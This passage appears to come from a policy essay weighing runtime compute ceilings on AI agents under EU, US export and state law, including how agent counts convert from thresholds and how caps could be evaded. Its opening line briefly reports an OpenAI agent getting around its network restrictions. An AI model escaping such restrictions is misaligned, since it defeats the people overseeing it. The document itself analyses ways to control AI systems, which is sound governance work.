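The main weakness of this argument is that compute measures work, and harm does not rise steadily with work. One stolen password can be worth more to an attacker than a million tokens of failed attempts. The OpenAI agent that got around its network restrictions in September sent only 19 questions.

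Proponents mostly concede that a ceiling alone is not enough to control a single very dangerous agent. Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and he combines his caps with liability and licensing. Scher and colleagues would prevent anyone from training a dangerous model. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic harm altogether. These answers are reasonable, but each relies on a second control for the most dangerous single agent, and the case for a ceiling alone is much more convincing for large fleets of agents.

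### How quickly efficiency erodes a cap

Like a training threshold, a fixed ceiling allows more work each year as software improves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A regulator would have to cut its limits at the same rate to keep pace. MIRI's limit of 16 H100s would fall to one H100 in about two and a half years, and Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s would fall to the speed of one H100 in ten and a half.

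Running costs may be falling much faster. Ruiloba Portilla's lower estimate was a 27-fold fall each year, which would take three years at the rate estimated for training. Part of that fall comes from cheaper chips and lower prices, which do not affect a limit set in FLOP. If all of it came from efficiency, then in three and a half years a single H100 could run what now takes all the compute Aguirre's cap allows.

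Both plans allow for revision. Aguirre's international agency could lower the caps, and the head of MIRI's technical body could make emergency changes that last up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. But if the limits keep falling, they will eventually cover ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues say that monitoring those would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

Their solution is to restrict research that makes AI more efficient. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only compute were limited, AI would keep improving through this research. They also worry about sudden advances like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by itself cut the compute needed about sevenfold. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors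 could interview them and protect whistleblowers. But research would be far harder to police than chips, because a researcher can test many ideas on a small model and leave with the results memorized.

Aguirre's more modest answer is that even a temporary ceiling would provide valuable time. That justifies a ceiling if governments use the time to develop something better, such as reliable tests of what a system can do.

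### Useful work that a ceiling would stop

Supporters of a slowdown often answer that people would keep the AI they have. Rodriguez says companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow and everybody could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. She adds that today's models could still transform science and medicine. The proposal by Scher and colleagues would also leave existing models running.

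This is a good defense of limits on training, but a runtime ceiling directly restricts the use of existing models. A hospital using ten thousand agents to review patients' scans could hit the limit just as an attacker could. Fist and colleagues want any policy to slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and a general ceiling on inference would do badly by that standard.

Aguirre would set the ceiling so high that it would affect only a few large companies. That would allow nearly all useful work, but also many harmful projects. A regulator could instead set different ceilings for different uses, with a high one for reviewing scans and a low one for agents that improve AI systems. The regulator would then need to know what the agents were doing, which would make a ceiling much less simple.

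### The power of whoever issues the licenses

Like chip kill switches, any runtime ceiling can be criticized for giving too much power to whoever controls it. Aguirre acknowledges that within a country his plan "looks a lot like a nationalization of computation". He thinks this is safer than governments merging with the leading AI companies and taking control of the models. Regulators would receive only data about chip use, with no direct access to models or their data. The system could also require several governors to sign before it granted or refused a license.

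Scher and colleagues argue that the alternative would concentrate power more. They write that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral control as safeguards.

The strength of this argument depends on what the ceiling prevents. Someone who expects superintelligence soon and believes the treaty would stop it may reasonably accept a powerful inspectorate. The argument is much weaker for a runtime ceiling that only slows agents down, because the authority would gain power over everyone's computing and the company would still build the superintelligence. MIRI's draft also gives two governments the deciding votes, at least at first, and countries outside the council would have little protection if those two agreed to restrict them.

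Chandra and colleagues would spread the decision most widely, but they note that whoever holds the license-signing key has the real authority. They would consider dividing the key among representatives of the people affected, or giving it to a regulator or an independent custodian. They also recommend that a vote to halt lead to a pause and a fair review, not an instant shutdown. This protects a business from a sudden campaign against it, but loses some of the speed that made a ceiling attractive.

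## Turning existing instruments into runtime limits

Aguirre's caps and MIRI's treaty would need new laws and new international bodies. Amending laws that already measure compute would probably be quicker. But they measure different quantities, and none measures the number of running agents, so a regulator would first have to work out how many agents each figure allows.

### Thresholds converted into agents

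Take an agent on a model with 100 billion active parameters that processes 50 tokens a second without a break. By the inference formula, it uses:

2 × 10¹¹ × 50 = 10¹³ FLOP/s

That comes to about 3.16 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a year, so the EU's threshold for systemic risk equals:

10²⁵ ÷ (3.16 × 10²⁰) ≈ 32,000 agents running for a year

The American trigger for remote access measures speed instead of a total. With 16-bit numbers, it equals:

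12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Chips that generate text run at only a small part of their peak speed. At 10% of peak, this capacity can run 7,500 agents at once. If the same chips trained a model at 40% of peak, they would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about a year.

| Figure | What it measures | Equivalent in running agents |
|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models: 10²³ FLOP | Training total | 320 for a year |
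| EU, systemic risk: 10²⁵ FLOP | Training total | 32,000 for a year |
| California and New York: 10²⁶ operations | Training total | 320,000 for a year |
| MIRI's draft treaty: 16 H100s | Chips held | 160 at once |
| Section 744.24: 12,000,000 TPP | Speed of chips | 7,500 at once |
| Executive Order 14110, clusters: 10²⁰ operations per second | Speed of chips | 1 million at once |

These equivalents depend heavily on the assumptions. A model with 10 billion active parameters needs a tenth of the compute per token, so every agent count rises tenfold. The counts rise fourfold if the agents spend three-quarters of their time waiting for tools, and fall by half if long contexts double the compute per token. The equivalents for chips also depend on how much of the peak speed the operator achieves. A capacity of 12,000,000 TPP runs 1,500 agents at 2% of peak speed and 30,000 at 40%. Using 8-bit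 numbers doubles the operations per second that the same TPP allows.

Together, these assumptions can change the result by a factor of 800. The trigger in section 744.24 is equivalent to 600,000 agents with the small model, 8-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed, but to 750 with the large model, long contexts, 16-bit numbers and 2% of peak speed. A regulator can use TPP to limit capacity, but can't use it to set a specific limit on the number of agents unless the rule also specifies the model and how it runs.

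Either way, a few server racks can run many agents. National Law Review calculates that four racks of Nvidia's GB200 servers total about 10.4 million TPP, just under the trigger. On the original assumptions, those racks could run about 6,500 agents.

If a legislature applied the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to inference, a single agent would take 32,000 years to reach it. A customer would have to rent about 28 million H100-hours to reach it in a year, which would cost $42 million to $84 million at the prices Denain and Wu assumed. Such a limit would affect almost no customers, but inference on OpenAI's scale would pass it within days. The choice of whose compute to count therefore matters at least as much as the number.

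### Whose compute to count

A law could set a ceiling for each agent, task, customer or data center. To compare them, here are four invented ceilings, using the same 100-billion-parameter model:

- per agent, 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 100 tokens a second
- per task, 10¹⁸ FLOP, or 5 million tokens
- per customer, 10²¹ FLOP a day, or nearly 1,200 agents running all day
- per data center, 10¹⁸ FLOP/s of actual work, or 100,000 agents at once

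| Case | Per agent | Per task | Per customer | Per data center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent tries 100 answers at once | Slows it 50-fold | Stops it after 17 minutes | No effect | No effect |
| One agent works steadily through 10 million tokens | No effect | Stops it halfway | No effect | No effect |
| One customer runs 5,000 agents, each on a 2-million-token task | No effect | No effect | Stops them after about five and a half hours | No effect |
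| The same 5,000 agents use ten accounts at ten providers | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| A developer runs 200,000 agents for its own staff at one site | No effect | No effect | No effect | Halves their work |

A ceiling per agent is the easiest to avoid, because anyone who reaches it can start another agent. It is still useful against a system that suddenly uses far more compute than its operator expected. A ceiling per task is harder to avoid if helper agents share the allowance of the agent that started them, but somebody has to decide when a task ends. If the customer decides, an agent can save its notes, close the task and open a new one with a fresh allowance.

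Only a ceiling per customer catches an ordinary fleet of agents. It requires the provider to know who the customer is, and Ansari points out that this is harder for inference than for training. A company training a large model books many chips for a long job, while inference arrives as many small requests, often from other programs. A provider could limit the burden by checking identities only above a certain level of use, as Egan and Heim proposed for chip rentals, but a customer could still avoid the check by splitting its use across several accounts below that level, unless providers reported to a central record.

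A ceiling per data center covers both the developer's own agents and open-weight models that customers run on rented chips. It also restricts every harmless user at the site. A developer with 200,000 agents could divide them among three sites and stay under each site's ceiling. Providers' existing records wouldn't be enough to enforce the ceiling. Ansari notes that their location data show where a request entered the system and where the provider routed it, but not which chip processed it.

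Counting linked sites together, as section 744.24 does, might not help if the groups of agents only send each other messages. A limit on the company's total compute across all the sites it uses would be harder to avoid.

The best combination would probably be a limit per customer, with developers treated as customers of their own data centers, and a lower limit per task for the few kinds of work where a single long attempt is dangerous. No existing law is written this way.

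### What the European Commission could do

The European Commission could take steps toward a runtime limit without a new law. Under Article 51, it can amend the thresholds by delegated act and add to the benchmarks and indicators used to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities.

The power to amend thresholds is poorly suited to limiting runtime compute. The Commission can clearly replace 10²⁵ with another number, but the Act applies that number to the computation used for training. Counting inference would change what the threshold measures. The EU treaties don't allow a delegated act to change the essential elements of a law, so a developer that challenged such a change in court would have a good case.

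The power over indicators looks more useful. The Commission could decide that a model has high-impact capabilities if it reaches a certain score when testers allow it 5 million tokens per task. This would account for what a model can do with heavy inference, without requiring anyone to monitor its users. Ansari describes a proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues to classify models by their performance in four cognitive domains instead of by compute. A version of this proposal with a stated inference budget would fit the Act fairly well.

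When the Commission designates an individual model, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the model's size, training data, training compute, test results and number of users. They also include its autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use, which all help make an agent powerful. The annex doesn't mention inference compute, but the Commission could add it, because the Act allows the criteria to be updated by delegated act.

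The EU AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This criterion counts business users rather than agents, so a model that only one bank uses, even for a million agents, does not meet it. The Commission could still designate that model on other grounds.

Classification requires developers to assess and reduce risk, but it does not cap use. To impose a cap, the Commission would need the powers described in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission can request that the developer take measures to reduce it. It can also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores such a request risks a fine.

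A runtime limit could be one of these measures. Suppose an evaluation found that a model became much better at breaking into computer networks when hundreds of copies worked together. The Commission could start a structured dialogue under the Act, and the developer could offer to limit each customer to 50 copies until it had fixed the problem. The Commission could then make that commitment binding by decision. This is the shortest legal route to a runtime limit in any of the laws considered here, because the developer can already count the copies each customer runs and knows how many its business can do without.

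For an evaluation, the Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code, through an API or by other means, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 92*. An API shows how a model behaves but not how many agents its developer is running. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that draft procedural rules would also have let the Commission inspect model weights and hosting infrastructure. The implementing regulation on EUR-Lex now governs these evaluations. Access to the infrastructure would matter most for a runtime limit because the developer keeps its usage records there.

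The Commission can use Article 93 only after finding a problem with a particular model, so it can't use the article to set a general ceiling for all agents. Recalling an open-weight model would not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

It is also unclear how far these powers apply to agents that a company builds and uses internally. Restricting a model's availability on the market would not affect a model used only inside the company, though a measure to reduce risk might. Ansari cites Pistillo's analysis that the Act covers internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions. This strengthens the case for covering internal agents, but Ansari adds that nobody has worked out what the duties would mean for inference.

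Article 93 is aimed at the model's developer, which raises a further difficulty with companies that build agents on somebody else's model. In practice, the developer can limit those companies through its API. Ansari cites Williams and colleagues, who would try voluntary guidance and duties on the original developer before regulating such companies directly. A binding commitment from the developer would be consistent with that order.

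### What US export law could do

The Bureau of Industry and Security could start with the licenses that section 744.24 already requires. It could approve a data center in Japan on condition that its Chinese customers use no more than a set number of chip-hours a month, or that the operator reports how much of their work is inference. The January conditions on H200 sales, which require facilities to limit rentals, are a partial precedent.

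A monthly total would fix a weakness in the present trigger, which doesn't account for how long a customer uses its chips. A Chinese company can rent 700 H100s without reaching the trigger, and at 16 bits and 10% of peak speed they would run almost 7,000 of the agents in the example. But a license condition wouldn't apply to this company, because the operator doesn't need a license to serve it. The bureau would have to lower the trigger or rewrite the rule to count use as well as speed.

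It has an opportunity to do so, because the comment period runs until January 19, 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding up sites. Most comments from industry will presumably ask for a higher threshold. A count of actual use might also appeal to some operators, since it would not penalize them for idle capacity.

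Operators may have to collect some of the necessary information anyway. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks they may need to know how customers use their capacity, and that existing contracts may not give them a right to that information. A new contract could require monthly usage totals at little extra cost.

The law applies very broadly to hardware. Morrison Foerster notes that the law sets no minimum share of American content, so a covered US chip remains covered after a foreign company builds it into its own server.

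The November rule removed the export control on model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight. The bureau can still attach conditions to the chips that run a model, but it no longer separately requires a license to send an advanced closed model's weights abroad. A limit on only the most capable models would therefore be harder to write into export rules than a limit on all use of a group of chips.

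The bureau's legal power to cap use is less certain. The November rule's stated purpose includes running models as well as training them, but WilmerHale already questions the bureau's authority over remote computing, and a cap on tokens would regulate the service even more directly.

A license condition would be easier to defend than a general cap, because it is part of an authorization for physical chips and the applicant accepts it in exchange for permission. If Congress passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bureau would have explicit power over remote access, which would make both easier to defend. But the act concerns foreign users, so it would not create a general limit on agents.

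### The gap inside the United States

The United States has no domestic counterpart to section 744.24. A developer in Virginia that moves 100,000 chips from training to running its own agents exports nothing, so the export rules do not apply.

Executive Order 14110 came closer to what a runtime rule would need, because its reporting threshold for clusters also covered hardware used for inference. A revived version could also ask companies what share of their capacity they used for inference each quarter. Officials would then know roughly how many agents the largest clusters could have been running.

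A reporting duty is much easier to create than a ceiling. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information from industry. A permanent ceiling on what private companies do with their own chips would almost certainly need a new act of Congress. The act would have to define the unit of measurement, specify which companies it covers, count affiliates together, and authorize an official to inspect records and grant exceptions. It would also have to provide for appeals, because a company could lose a lot of money in the days it took to correct a mistaken refusal.

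Ansari mentions O'Keefe and Frazier's proposal for "automatability triggers", under which a rule takes effect only once AI has made compliance cheap enough. This could make such a law easier to pass. Reports of total tokens would probably meet that test already, since providers count tokens automatically, but tracing every helper that an agent starts might not.

State law is a better starting point for agents inside AI companies. Large developers already send California summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53, and the legislature could require those summaries to include total internal inference and the largest number of agents running at once. New York's new office could ask for similar figures if the state legislature gave it the power.

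California could even keep its current threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also apply it to the inference that a company runs for its own staff in a year. That is about what 32,000 H100s would perform running all year at 10% of peak speed. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had more than fifty times that many at the end of 2025. The threshold would therefore cover the largest developers, including one that used a smaller model very heavily, and exempt nearly everyone else.

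Turning that report into a state ceiling would be much riskier. Developers could move the work to data centers in other states, and the federal government, which already opposes state AI laws, would have a strong reason to sue.

Courts could also use runtime records without any threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that judges could treat training compute as evidence of how foreseeable a harm was. Runtime records might be better evidence. A company that gave an agent a hundred times its usual compute would struggle to argue that it had no reason to expect unusual results. This would encourage caution only among companies that expect someone to discover the harm and sue.

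### Privacy, searches and trade

Collecting these records also raises legal problems. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues, who find that domestic compute governance faces serious privacy obstacles even where the technology works. He thinks these obstacles are greater for inference than for training.

In the United States, the constitutional question is whether the government needs a warrant. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that bank customers had no constitutional protection for records their bank kept about them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), it refused to apply the same reasoning to phone-location records, because they reveal so much about a person's life. A monthly total of a customer's tokens looks more like the bank records, but a log showing when each agent ran, and for whom, begins to look like the location records, even if it contains no prompt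 text.

The law also protects providers from some inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because the hotels had no chance to object to a neutral decision-maker first. A law that let inspectors read a provider's meters at any moment might fail for the same reason. Scheduled reports, with a quick hearing for disputed inspections, would be less open to challenge, though the court has been more tolerant of searches in a few closely regulated industries. In Europe, data-protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need, which also favors totals over detailed logs.

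Trade law gives regulators a reason to limit FLOP rather than tokens. The World Trade Organization's agreement on services restricts quotas on the output of a service in markets that a country has agreed to open, but a footnote exempts limits on inputs. A cap on tokens looks like an output quota, while a cap on FLOP or chip-hours looks like a limit on an input. This argument is untested, and a complaining country could reply that, for a given model, capping FLOP amounts to capping tokens.

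A ceiling that applied only to customers from certain countries would also discriminate between trading partners, so a government would have to justify it under the agreement's national security exception. Governments claim wide discretion under such exceptions, but a WTO panel ruled in 2019 that it could review Russia's use of a similar one in a dispute with Ukraine over goods in transit. A ceiling would be easiest to defend if it applied equally to domestic and foreign companies. The export rules can't do this, because their purpose is to treat some countries differently.

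The table sets out what each instrument would need in order to limit running agents.

| Instrument | What it measures now | What would have to change | Technical means available | Who would remain outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licenses | Speed, density and memory bandwidth of chips at sale | Conditions on use after delivery | Reports of chip activity now; metered licenses only after more research | Chips in the United States; chips already sold without conditions |
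| Section 744.24 | Speed of chips available to companies from listed countries | Conditions on chip-hours or tokens; preferably clear authority from Congress | Billing records and providers' rate limits | US data centers; customers from other countries; customers below the trigger |
| Chip Security Act, if it passes | Whether exported chips are where they should be | A duty to count or limit computation | Location checks; rough activity data from Fleet Intelligence | Chips in the United States; chips not meant for data centers |
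| EU AI Act, Article 51 and Annex XIII | Training FLOP, capabilities and number of users | Tests with a stated inference budget; inference compute as a criterion | Capability tests and providers' usage totals | Everyone, as far as a ceiling is concerned, because classification does not limit use |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Risks found when the Commission evaluates a model | A requested measure or binding commitment that contains a ceiling | The developer's own meters and limits | Users of downloaded weights; possibly the developer's own staff |
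| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Training operations and company revenue | Reports on internal inference; new legislation for any ceiling | Developers' internal usage records | Companies below the revenue test; people running open-weight models themselves |
| US federal law on domestic use | Nothing since the revocation of Executive Order 14110 | A reporting duty, then an act of Congress for a ceiling | Cluster reports, billing records and provider limits | Small operators below whatever threshold Congress chose |
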